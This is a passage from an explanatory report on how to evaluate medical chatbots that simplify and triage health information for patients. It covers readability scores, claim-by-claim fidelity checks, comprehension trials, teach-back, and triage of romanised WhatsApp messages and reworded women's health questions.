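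Ordinary editing can do the same thing less visibly. Suppose a woman asks what to do when her husband, who has diabetes, has low blood sugar. Here are four versions of one piece of advice:

| Advice | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|
| Give him juice if his blood sugar is low, unless he is too sleepy to swallow. | 5.4 |
| Give him juice if his blood sugar is low. Do not give juice if he is too sleepy to swallow. | 1.9 |
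| Give him juice if his blood sugar is low. He may be too sleepy to swallow. | 1.5 |
| Give him juice if his blood sugar is low. | 1.0 |

All four would pass the validator, but the first breaks MediClear's limit on sentence length, so the model would have to split or cut it. The second is a good split because it keeps the exception as an instruction. The third turns the exception into a remark and the fourth drops it. With either one, she might give juice to a man who could choke on it, so these two get the lowest grades.

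A strict target can also reject writing that patients like. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of work on outpatient clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 rewrote doctors' letters in plainer language. Readability did not improve significantly on four of five formulas, and a validator set to grade 6 would probably have rejected every rewritten letter. Yet all 15 patient representatives preferred the new letters, and they rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 with them, compared with 2.61 with the originals.

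Some developers go further and train models to write at a set reading level, as measured by the formula. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) judges its trained model partly by how closely its texts match a requested reading level. Qiu and colleagues rewarded three small open models for writing close to grade 6 and avoiding professional terms. Their most effective method cut the average grade by 41.4%, but answers often lost information. On questions asking for advice, Llama 3.1 8B's grade fell from 7.6 to 5.4 and its accuracy from 72.3% to 64.8%. The researchers measured accuracy by having GPT-4o-mini use each response to answer a multiple-choice question based on the reference answer, so lower accuracy means that more responses lacked the information the question asked about. In one case, the trained model named statins as a cholesterol drug but covered the other types in one vague sentence.

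### Four ways to change the meaning

Simplifying a text can change its meaning by omission (leaving out a fact), unsupported addition (adding something the source doesn't contain), distortion (changing what a fact means) or overgeneralisation (applying a claim to people or situations the source doesn't cover).

Distortion often comes from replacing a medical term with a friendlier one. One of the leaflets that Will and colleagues tested listed coronary microvascular disease, which affects the heart's smallest blood vessels. Gemini 1.5 Flash called it ["tiny heart trouble"], which applies "tiny" to the trouble rather than the vessels, though the trouble may be serious.

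Additions are hard to avoid because plain language needs explanations that a text for professionals leaves out. In *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of plain-language summaries, experts check the added material for wrong definitions of medical terms, everyday synonyms that change the medical meaning, and wrong background information. A rule against adding anything, like MediClear's, prevents some of these errors, but it also makes the model less likely to explain a word that the source leaves undefined.

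### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

The most direct way to find these errors is to break the source and the rewrite into single claims and compare them. Take this invented sentence from a reference text:

> Metformin is a treatment for type 2 diabetes, causes less gastrointestinal upset with meals, and is contraindicated in severe renal impairment.

Suppose a chatbot simplifies it like this:

> Metformin is for people with diabetes. Take it with food each morning. It stops an upset stomach.

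The evaluator first checks whether each claim in the source appears in the rewrite, then whether each claim in the rewrite appears in the source.

| Source | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treats type 2 diabetes | For people with diabetes | Overgeneralised |
| Better with meals | Take it with food | Kept |
| Meals reduce the stomach upset it causes | It stops an upset stomach | Distorted |
| Not for people with severe kidney disease | – | Omitted |
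| – | Each morning | Unsupported addition |

The rewrite accurately keeps only one of the four source claims. The evaluator needs both passes, one through the source to find the missing kidney warning and one through the rewrite to find the added "each morning". That addition may be harmless for one patient but wrong for another whose doctor prescribed two doses a day.

The rewrite has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.7, so MediClear's validator would accept it. Here is a version that keeps all four claims:

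> Metformin is a drug for type 2 diabetes. Take it with food so it is less likely to upset your stomach. Do not take it if you have severe kidney disease.

The version that keeps the content has a reading grade of 4.4, and by the readability formula it is no harder than the shorter version. But it takes 31 words instead of 17, which matters to a slow reader.

A claim-by-claim check needs rules about what to count. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), annotators compare summaries written for patients against the hospital's record of their stay, and mark claims that the record doesn't support, that contradict it or that are medically wrong. They don't mark general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed, even if the record never mentions it. Without that exception, a chatbot would lose points for telling patients to see a doctor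 if they get worse.

The check also does not test whether the source is correct. If the source recommends an outdated dose of zinc, a faithful rewrite will repeat that dose and pass. Someone still has to compare the source with current guidance.

### How much models leave out

Chen and Wang (2026) ran a large check of this kind in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*. They had six models rewrite 100 medical abstracts for middle-school and postgraduate readers, at different lengths. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of Llama, as available between March and May 2025. GPT-4 then listed every link between a disease and a related factor, such as a cause, symptom or drug, and compared the lists from the original and rewritten abstracts.

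On average the rewrites lost about half of these links and added about 10% that were new. Middle-school versions lost 6 to 13 percentage points more than postgraduate ones. Even when the models had to make a text 75% longer, they left out about a third or more of the links. Prompting the models to stick to the source and avoid their typical errors usually changed the results by less than ten points.

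GPT-4 had difficulty matching facts to their plainer rewordings. Of the links that at first looked new, 65 to 86% were the original facts reworded. Yet Chen and Wang reclassified no more than 5% of the apparent omissions as rewordings. That share is surprisingly small, so the true loss may be below half. Two researchers checked 30% of GPT-4's output at each stage and found errors in less than 10% of what they checked.

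Clinicians who judge simplified texts as a whole are much less concerned. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (2026), a systematic review, found that they rated the simplified reports as largely accurate and complete, with clinically significant errors in a small proportion. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated the simplified summaries as complete in 78% of ratings when the model worked on the whole text at once, and in 92% when it worked section by section. The share of ratings that called the text correct was slightly lower with the section-by-section method, at 80% compared with 85%. The improvement in completeness just missed statistical significance, but the method needs few resources and is worth testing further.

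These results are compatible with Chen and Wang's if most of the lost facts don't matter to patients. A research abstract contains many details that few patients need, and Chen and Wang counted each one equally. Clinicians weigh the details by importance, but they may miss omissions.

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid found omissions in smaller models too. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), they used 50 medical reports based on cases from a Spanish society of family doctors. Experts in accessible writing produced three independent plain-language versions of each report, and the researchers used these to train and test six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to the Spanish model RigoChat-v2 7B. All four model families removed clinical details that patients needed, invented or altered facts,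 and wrote fragmented sentences or made abrupt jumps. The article gives no rates for these errors. A rule to split every long sentence encourages fragments and abrupt jumps, and a reading-grade formula scores the result as easier to read.

Most studies of simplified leaflets would not have found the omissions. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 such studies. All 31 measured readability, 20 examined whether the content was still correct or complete, and only one rated omissions directly. Accuracy ranged from 48 to 100%, but much of that variation is probably due to differences in how thoroughly each team checked and what it counted as an error.

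### When is it right to leave something out?

Good plain writing deliberately omits some information. *JEBS* (2025), a dataset of simplified medical terms, includes omission among the accepted ways to handle a difficult term, with a warning that removing too much can confuse readers. At least 40% of the links that Chen and Wang's models dropped concerned the causes and mechanisms of disease. A patient can treat low blood sugar without knowing how insulin moves glucose into cells. But about 18% of the dropped links concerned drugs, a category that includes reasons not to take a drug.

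*MedVAL* (2025), a method for checking medical texts with language models, has the checker judge missing information by its clinical impact and the nature of the task. That seems right, and the task can matter as much as the impact. For a patient deciding whether to have an operation, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends that a simplified text keep all the material risks, the alternatives and any numerical estimates. She needs these to make a real choice, even though they aren't instructions. A leaflet on how to look after the wound could leave out most of them.

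Clinical impact also depends on the reader, so it is hard to judge from the text alone. A doctor who has just seen a patient's normal kidney results can leave the kidney warning out of her advice about metformin. MediClear doesn't have those results, so it would have to keep the warning or ask about kidney disease first.

Evaluators can make these judgments more consistent by deciding which claims are essential before they see any rewrites. Otherwise they may read a smooth, friendly text and assume that whatever it lacks was unimportant. One way to draw up the list, based on the Madrid study's design, is to have three experts independently simplify the same report. If all three keep a detail, a chatbot should not drop it without good reason. If all three leave it out, the chatbot should not lose points for doing the same. Where the experts disagree, a clinician should decide, probably with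 a patient's opinion as well.

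## Trials that test what readers understood

A rewrite can keep every essential claim and still fail because the patient doesn't understand it. Checking this requires giving the patient a comprehension test.

### Multiple-choice questions on simplified texts

Google ran one of the largest tests of this kind. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, describe a simplifier built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model that Google has since replaced. Over 824 rounds, other Gemini models scored the simplifier's rewrites for readability and fidelity and revised its instructions. The fidelity check compared the original and the rewrite claim by claim, as in the metformin example, and deducted two points for a missing claim and four for an untrue addition.

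The researchers then recruited 4,563 adults through a survey platform, although the paper's participant tables add up to 4,813. Each person read texts on one of six subjects, such as law, personal finance or biomedical research, and people with a background in a subject could not be in its group. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the original texts, the simplified ones or both, and to answer with or without being able to look back at the text. Working from the originals, without seeing the simplified versions, they wrote two questions for each text, with five options per question.

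Among people who could look back at the text, those with the original versions got 44.3% of the questions right and those with the simplified versions 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. For the overall average to be 3.9, scores on the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have fallen by roughly two points. People who could not look back scored up to nine points lower with either version, but simplification still raised their scores by about four points. Simplification therefore helped people remember the text, not just find the answers.

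The biomedical result matters most for patients, but it depends on only five texts and ten questions. Three of those questions, with gains of 38, 28 and 28 points, account for about two-thirds of the overall gain. The 38-point gain was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring and emphysema. In the rewrite, "gas exchange is impaired" became "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly".

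The same rewrite also mistakenly changes "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify the disease more often, to "becoming more common". A reader could answer the question about the lungs correctly and still believe that the disease is spreading. A comprehension test with two questions per text will miss most errors of this kind, so it can't replace checking the rewrite claim by claim.

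Simplified texts also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and literature, where scores apparently did not. Simpler wording can evidently make people feel they understand more than they do, which is a good reason not to rely on clarity ratings like those from the urology patients in Mannheim.

### Two plain summaries for breast cancer patients

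Guidroz and colleagues compared difficult texts with easier ones, while a Croatian trial published in October 2026 compared two sets of texts that were both supposed to be plain. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) point out in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* that these summaries are often too difficult for the general public. A chatbot might write better ones cheaply.

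The trial took place at the University Hospital of Split, with 133 patients whose breast cancer had not spread. It randomly assigned 67 of them to read Cochrane's own summaries in Croatian and 66 to read summaries by ChatGPT-4o. All the patients read about exercise during treatment and about psychological support. The trial's registration, University of Split's *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*, describes a five-question test on the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. Patients also rated from 0 to 100 how clear and trustworthy the summaries were and how strongly they intended to follow the advice, which was the main outcome.

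Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in comprehension or any other outcome. Because a small trial can miss a real difference, the researchers also tested whether the groups' scores were close enough to count as equivalent, and for comprehension they were. This is useful evidence, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers added the test after the fact.

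ChatGPT's version affected comprehension differently for exercise and psychological support, so a hospital could not assume from the average result that summaries on a third topic, such as diet, would do equally well. The result also does not show that plain language makes no difference, because neither group read the scientific abstract. If both sets of summaries were too difficult for some patients, those patients would have done badly in either group.

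### Where people and chatbots lose information

Patients have to describe their problem to a chatbot before they get any advice to read. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested this whole exchange in a trial run from Oxford with 1,298 participants from across the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. Those without a chatbot could use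 whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions. On average, the models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Participants using the models did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as participants with no chatbot. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants in every group tended to choose too low a level of care, an error that doctors call under-triage.

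The gap was much larger for naming a condition. The odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
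| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 points disappeared before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least another 31 disappeared afterwards.

The early loss happened largely because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

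Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign. That was some reason for different advice, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference as inconsistency. Still, a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough that GPT-4o should have asked the second participant how the headache began.

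The later loss happened after the chatbot had given a useful answer. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so some of the drop comes from participants giving shorter lists, but patients at home also have to choose among a chatbot's suggestions.

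GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in its conversations about twice as often as its users identified one, so grading only the transcripts would have been misleading. Testing the models without users would have been even more misleading. Command R+ performed worst of the three on its own and best in conversation with users, although the margins of error for the conversation results overlap.

Bean and colleagues did not vary the wording of the answers, so we can't tell how much of the later loss plainer language would prevent. Participants may have found the answers hard to read, or they may have read them easily but not known which suggestion to believe. The three models are also out of date, and newer ones may reduce the early loss by asking better questions. A completed trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language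 model collaboration*, could help settle this. In it, members of the public in China used either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine.

### Teach-back

Multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because readers can often find the right option by matching words. If the mother in the first section reads answer C and is then asked to choose what her child needs after each stool, she can pick "ORS" because she has just seen it, without knowing what ORS is or how to make it.

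Teach-back avoids this. A doctor or nurse explains something, asks the patient to say it back in her own words, and explains it differently if anything is missing or wrong. Weiss recommends this method instead of asking "Do you understand?".

A chatbot could do the same. After its advice on diarrhoea, it could ask the mother what she will give her child today and what would make her go to the clinic. Suppose she replies:

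> I'll mix the packet with clean water and give him sips, and the zinc every day. If I see blood I'll take him in.

An evaluator would compare this with a list of essential claims written beforehand. She has understood most of the treatment but mentions only one danger sign. Even if she had read answer D, which includes every danger sign and would pass a check of the text, she might stay at home with a child who is having fits. The chatbot could then explain the other signs and ask her again. Evaluators should record her first and last attempts separately, to show how well the original answer worked and how well the whole conversation did.

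Teach-back doesn't measure whether the chatbot's advice is accurate. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose of zinc and a mother repeats it perfectly, she passes. For the same reason, the chatbot's reply is a poor standard for grading her answer. Her score also depends on how well she expresses herself, so a mother who types with difficulty may understand far more than she writes. A fair test for patients with low literacy would have to let them answer aloud.

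The choice of questions also matters. *EHRTutor* (2023) describes an early chatbot that quizzed patients about their hospital discharge instructions. Physicians who reviewed its conversations found the questions helpful, but some conversations skipped key points, and some questions required the patient to remember too many medical terms. A patient who takes the right tablets every morning may fail such a question because she can't recall their names. One suggested fix was to give some of the answers as examples and ask the patient for the rest. This makes the questions easier, but the evaluator can't test whether the patient already knew the answers given.

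Open-ended questions also require participants who care about the result. Guidroz and colleagues tried them in a pilot but dropped them because many answers were too short to judge. They suspect that survey participants wanted to finish quickly. A mother with a sick child has more reason to answer fully, so teach-back may suit a clinic better than an online panel.

### Few participants had low literacy

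None of the three trials seems to have tested how well its participants could read. The closest figure for low literacy is from Google's trial, in which 129 people, about 3%, either had not finished high school or declined to give their education. Two-thirds of that trial's participants said they were extremely confident in understanding complex written English. Bean and colleagues asked about education and fluency in English, but their article does not report how many participants had low literacy. The Split trial required patients to be able to read and understand Croatian, and its registered plan does not include a reading test.

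All three trials also required a lot of reading. Participants in the Oxford trial, for example, had to read a three-part scenario, type messages and read the replies. People who cannot read could not have taken part, and those who find reading hard would have had little reason to sign up.

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, a trial with 465 participants, deliberately excluded weak readers by admitting only people who rated their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* covers two randomised experiments in which participants only rated their own understanding, and the researchers collected no data on education or health literacy.

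Jang and colleagues measured health literacy in a trial of NoteAid-Chatbot, their system for explaining discharge notes. Thirteen students played patients, took a standard health literacy test, and then spent 15 minutes learning about a real discharge note from the chatbot, an expert or another student. The groups averaged between 33 and 36 out of 36 on the literacy test. On the comprehension test, students taught by the chatbot got 72% right, compared with 75% for those taught by the expert and 65% for those taught by other students. Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot teaches better than non-experts. But each group had only four or five students, and with five to ten questions per note, the chatbot's lead over the student teachers is less than one question per student.

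Applying the numbers from any of these trials to patients with low literacy would be a mistake. Simplification might help them more than it helped Google's participants, since the gains tended to be largest on the questions that people found hardest. It might also help them less, because the simplified text about lung disease still contains "immunomodulatory factors" and "obstructive and restrictive problems", and a reader who gives up at the first of these phrases will miss the rest. The gap in the Oxford trial would probably be wider for weak readers, because describing symptoms in writing and comparing several suggestions both take literacy, although a voice chatbot might narrow the gap.

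Recruiting less educated people is feasible. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed results from 592 Australian adults, none with a university education. However, they measured whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions, not whether they understood the answers. Lacking a degree is also an imperfect indicator of low literacy, since many people without one read well.

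The closest thing to a chatbot trial for patients with low literacy comes from China. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* is the developers' account of P&P Care, a chatbot they designed with rural residents and health workers. They found that existing tools required too much health literacy and comfort with medical jargon. They also found two problems that a test of the chatbot's answers would not have revealed. One older woman was more afraid of not knowing how to start the conversation than of getting a wrong answer, so the team made a short video on how to begin. In a mountainous region, users completed only 40% of consultations until the team adapted the software to slow connections.

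The trial of P&P Care had 2,113 participants from 11 provinces. According to the study's abstract, which the website OwnYourAI reproduces, everyone consulted the chatbot, and a randomly assigned group took its online lessons first. That group scored 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, compared with 2.34 for the rest, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The lessons therefore had a sizeable effect, but the trial can't show whether the chatbot's answers were easier to understand, because it had no comparison group that used a different chatbot or none at all. Neither the abstract nor the website reports how many participants had low literacy.

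### What a trial costs

Jang and colleagues call human evaluation expensive and note that it undermines the scalability of automatic scoring. Experts' time is harder to get than money to pay participants. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, or about £3,000 in total, and the students in the NoteAid study each got a $10 gift card. The Oxford scenarios, however, required seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience. Guidroz and colleagues found choosing texts and writing questions so laborious that they added participants instead, so thousands of people answered only 62 different questions.

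A trial with weak readers would cost more per person, because researchers would have to recruit through clinics or adult literacy classes instead of an online panel, and someone would have to read the questions aloud. But the trial need not be large. If weak readers' scores vary about as much as scores did in Google's study, about 45 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain as big as the one on biomedical texts. Detecting a gain of four points would take about 590 per group. A sensible first trial would therefore compare versions that differ a great deal, such as answers A and D, and leave small refinements for later.

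Automatic scoring is cheap and fast. Software can score a new model overnight, whereas Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published 16 months later, after developers had released several generations of newer models. This speed is an advantage if the scores predict how people will do when they use the model, but the two kinds of score that Bean and colleagues checked did not predict this.

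In one test, researchers gave the models 236 multiple-choice medical questions on the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

The other was a simulated patient, the method Jang and colleagues used to train NoteAid-Chatbot. GPT-4o played the participant and consulted each of the three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also much too uniform. Each combination of chatbot and scenario ran ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how difficult real people found it, so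 a developer who relied on them would not know which scenarios to fix.

Developers could instruct a model to act like a patient who reads poorly, but they would have to check the imitation against real people. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) reports such a check for different levels of education, comparing models' answers about discharge summaries with those of 96 people. Only three of the 96 had not finished high school, which is too few to show whether a model can imitate people with that little schooling.

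The same check would make any automatic score more useful. Researchers could test once how well weak readers understand a few dozen answers that vary in wording, length and order. Until the next trial, they could use only the scores that correlated with those readers' understanding.

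## Questions written the way patients write them

Most automatic scores come from tidy, correctly spelled questions, but a mother may type Hindi in Latin letters, spell a symptom by its sound or send a voice message. If the chatbot misunderstands her, its answer won't address her question, however plainly it is written.

### Triage of real WhatsApp messages

In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian non-profit. They drew 3,153 single messages about pregnancy and newborn babies from about 133,000 conversations. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. Many were romanised, meaning typed in Latin letters instead of the language's own script. This was true of 82% of the messages in Hindi, 73% in Telugu, 64% in Punjabi, 45% in Kannada, 41% in Nepali and 39% in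 Marathi. A benchmark that tests Hindi only in Devanagari therefore leaves out most of what this service's Hindi-speaking users write.

The models had to triage each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or, if it was too vague to judge, "insufficient information". Human annotators had already done the same, following guidelines developed with specialists in maternal and newborn care. When annotators independently labelled 200 of the messages, they agreed on 87.5%.

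Khullar and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines recall and precision. For emergencies, recall is the share of real emergencies that the model labels as emergencies, and precision is the share of its emergency labels that are right.

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a batch contains 20 emergencies, and a model flags 15 messages, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 68.6%. The researchers calculated F1 for each of the three labels and then averaged them, giving more weight to the labels with more messages. Here are the results for GPT-4o, from 2024, and Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from 2025:

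| Language | GPT-4o, native script | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native script | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| All six | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

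Both models did worse on romanised messages in every language. The bottom row understates the drop. GPT-4o lost 2.6 points overall, but at least 2.7 in each language and more than 8 in three of them. The mix of languages raises the overall romanised score relative to the native-script score, because about 40% of the romanised messages are in Hindi, which both models handle relatively well, while 24% of the native-script messages are in Marathi, their weakest language.

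F1 also doesn't fully reflect some of the errors. Khullar and colleagues report how many messages each model got right, and by that count GPT-4o's accuracy fell 6.7 points, from 74.3% to 67.6%. Many of the new errors were ordinary questions that the model labelled "insufficient information". These errors lower recall for non-emergencies but not precision, and the "insufficient information" label has almost no weight in the average because only 2.4% of messages belong in that category.

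The other large models also did worse on romanised text, and so did Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, which lost nearly 7 points. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested 19 newer models on general rather than medical tasks, and nearly all were still less accurate with romanised instructions that mixed English and Indian languages than with English ones.

### Is it the script or the patients?

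People who write in Latin letters may ask vaguer questions or make more typing mistakes than people who write in Devanagari. If so, the script itself would not be the cause of worse answers.

To check, Khullar and colleagues took 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, which physicians had already sorted by urgency. They had GPT-4o translate each prompt into all six languages, once in native script and once romanised. Across five models, F1 was 5.4 points lower on average for the romanised versions. Since the medical content was meant to be the same, this is good evidence that the script itself causes much of the gap. It's less certain that the drop would be the same size for real users. GPT-4o probably spells romanised Hindi more regularly than people do, which would make the test too easy, but it may also translate less accurately into romanised text,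 which would make the test too hard.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at the non-profit. They multiplied the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014 by the share of romanised messages in their sample (56%) and by an average performance loss of 8.6%. The estimate deserves little weight because it assumes that every one of those people sends a message for a model to triage, and because the 56% depends partly on how many messages the researchers drew in each language.

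### What happens to emergencies

The most important result for safety is that the models found almost the same share of emergencies in either script. These are averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3:

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
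| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Romanisation mostly led the models to reply that they lacked information, and they classified fewer emergencies as non-emergencies. Whether this is safer depends on what the chatbot does next. The mother may lose only a few minutes if it asks a useful question or passes the message to a nurse, but she may give up if it tells her to rephrase, particularly if typing the first message was hard.

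The change clearly worsens how the models handle non-emergencies. Among 1,000 such messages, they would needlessly ask 124 more people for details and raise 36 more false alarms. One woman asked in romanised Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o recognised this as a general question but still labelled it too vague, although it correctly labelled similar questions in English and native-script Marathi as non-emergencies.

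The 1.4-point gap in emergency recall is also much less alarming than the low recall overall. The models missed about a third of emergencies in both scripts, and 32% in English. An evaluator who only compared scripts could pass a service that misses emergencies at the same high rate in all of them.

The causes of the errors vary by language. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote while triaging messages, and judge whether it had understood them. GPT-5.1 attributed 27% of Qwen3-32B's errors on romanised Hindi to misunderstanding, compared with 81% on romanised Kannada. In one example, a woman wrote in romanised Punjabi that she was seven months pregnant and couldn't feel the baby move. Qwen3-32B thought she meant a seven-month-old baby who was not moving. Either would be urgent, so the model could have chosen the right triage label and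 then given advice for the wrong patient.

### Converting messages to native script

Romanised messages can be converted to native script before the model triages them. When GPT-4o did the conversion, its own F1 on those messages rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating the messages into English helped slightly less, with scores of 78.9 and 77.1. After conversion to native script, both models scored about as well as they did on messages originally typed in it, which is more evidence that the script causes most of the gap.

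A prompt can raise F1 while causing the model to miss more emergencies. Khullar and colleagues also tried a single prompt in which the model first converted and cleaned up the message, then reasoned step by step and chose a label. On romanised messages, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but its emergency recall fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. A developer who chose prompts by F1 would have adopted this one, and the service would have missed about 13 more of every 100 emergencies.

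The method they recommend uses that prompt only when the model first answers "insufficient information". GPT-4o's F1 on romanised messages then reached 82.5, and its emergency recall reached 69.3%. Recall can't fall, because the second pass doesn't recheck messages already flagged as emergencies. The second pass can create false alarms, but the higher F1 suggests that it did more good than harm. The method also requires less processing, since GPT-4o had to reprocess only 24% of the messages.

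### One concern in six forms

Patients who use the same script still word their questions differently. In *HerHealthEval*, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 concerns about menstruation, hormones and fertility in six forms: standard, clinical, everyday, hedged or indirect, worried, and deliberately missing relevant details. "I have irregular menstrual bleeding" might become "my period is all over the place". They then translated all 540 questions into French and Modern Standard Arabic, and native speakers checked the translations.

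In the test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had to name the type of concern, choose a risk level and say whether it needed more information. In English, it gave all six forms the same risk level in 64.4% of cases and the same type of concern in only 15.6%. These figures slightly understate the model's consistency, because they include the form with missing details, which might well lead a careful reader to a different answer.

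Albattra and colleagues then trained the model further on health questions in all three languages. Its consistency rose from 54.4% to 97.8% in French and from 45.6% to 96.7% in Arabic, because it now classified almost every question as routine. Of the 174 questions in each language for which the correct answer was to see a doctor, it classified about 173 as routine in both French and Arabic, an under-triage rate of 99.4%.

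The cause was a mistake in the training labels. A simple rule had assigned them by searching doctors' answers for certain English keywords, including words for seeing a doctor. When the researchers applied the same rule to French and Arabic translations, it missed these words and labelled most of the questions routine. They later corrected this by taking each label from the English original, and trained the model again. The table gives the results for French, along with those of an imaginary program that ignores the question and always answers "routine":

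| Model | Same risk level for all six forms | Accuracy | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "routine" | 100% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 54.4% | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| Trained on faulty labels | 97.8% | 64.6% | 99.4% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 46.7% | 67.7% | 57.2% |

Consistency measures only whether the answer changes with the wording of the question, so the program that ignores what the patient writes gets a perfect score. The corrected model is the best of the four at sending women to a doctor but the worst on consistency. The four also differ little in accuracy, because 64.4% of the questions are routine and a model can get all of those right without any skill.

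An evaluator could instead count a case as correct only if the model gets every complete form of the question right, and report the results separately for each risk level. The "routine" program would then score 100% on routine cases and 0% on the 29 cases that need a doctor. Consistency would still be worth reporting, but only alongside these scores.

The test labels also came from the keyword rule, applied to the English answers. No clinician decided which women needed a doctor, so the under-triage rates measure disagreement with the rule and may differ substantially from the true rates. The 174 questions are 29 cases in six forms each, so the results are less precise than they would be with 174 separate cases. Neither weakness casts doubt on the collapse, because no sensible set of labels would mark nearly every question as routine in French and Arabic but not the same questions in English.

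Even with corrected labels, the trained model detected missing details in almost none of the incomplete questions, compared with 81 to 89% before training, depending on the language. The models in *Script Gap* had the opposite fault and requested details that they didn't need. An evaluation therefore has to include both complete and incomplete questions, or a model can score well by always requesting more details or by never doing so.

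### How much variation is normal?

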